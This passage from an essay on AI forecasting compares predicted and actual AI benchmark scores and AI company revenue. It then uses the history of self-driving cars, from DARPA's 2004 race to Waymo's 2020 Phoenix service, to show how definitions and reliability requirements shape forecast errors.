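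Kokotajlo also co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, whose predicted horizons were more than 100 times the internal ones in Naam's comparison. The scenario also overestimated progress on benchmarks and other measurable quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that these had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Part of the difference Naam found for this scenario is therefore ordinary forecasting error.

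### Revenue

Forecasters surveyed by the website AI Digest underestimated AI's practical use in 2025 more than its test scores. The reverse would be expected if AI were improving mainly at tests. The 421 respondents predicted both benchmark scores and several measures of AI's wider effects, and Epoch AI found their benchmark forecasts mostly close. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, they predicted 60% and the best result was 72.6%.

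Forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That is still well short of the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

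The respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI suggests that they were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Revenue is imperfect evidence of useful work, because customers may pay for tools they are only trying out, and agents that run for hours use a lot of paid computing whether or not they succeed. But sales that continue to grow are hard to explain if the tools do not help.

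Revenue also shows that adoption is not always slow. People might pay for a model that finishes half of its tasks if checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves. Forecasters could fairly date the milestone to 2025 if they meant useful help with software, but not if they meant a replacement for software engineers.

Not every practical effect in the survey came sooner than expected. Respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The higher-than-expected revenue shows that test scores aren't the only measure to have exceeded expectations, but it is one result from one year and doesn't show how much of any particular job AI can do.

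### Driving

Driving took much longer to go from a convincing demonstration to practical use. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers could not be expected to do. The driver has to interpret a stream of sights and sounds, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing down rules for this. The example seemed reasonable at the time. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over roughly 140 miles of desert, and none got further than eight miles.

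In October 2010 Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control, including 1,000 miles with none. A trained driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Many people still concluded that computers had mastered driving, Levy and Murnane's example, six years after the book. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

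Most of those ten years went into making the cars reliable, including in rare situations they could not yet handle. The early tests could prove little about reliability. If a car travels n miles without a failure, its record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n per mile. A thousand miles without human control is therefore compatible with a car that needs help every 330 miles on average. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles, so a car would have to travel about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse.

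Regulation caused some further delay. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years after the service opened in Phoenix. Any part of that time when the cars were already safe enough should not count in judging a forecast about ability. But regulators were partly judging safety, so it is hard to separate delay caused by slow approval from delay caused by low reliability.

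Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their example has no F. Suppose a reader of their book had predicted in 2004 that cars would drive themselves by 2030, with nobody at the wheel. Judged by Google's 2010 tests, that forecast looks 20 years too late. If the Phoenix service counts as the ability, it arrived only ten years early, and the other ten years come from the difference in definition.

Other forecasters were too optimistic. Mitchell's examples of failed predictions include companies' promises of self-driving cars for 2020. Waymo's Phoenix service opened that year, so a lenient judge could say they came true on time. But its cars could carry the public without a driver only in part of the Phoenix area, so anyone who had meant a car that could drive wherever a person can would have been wrong.
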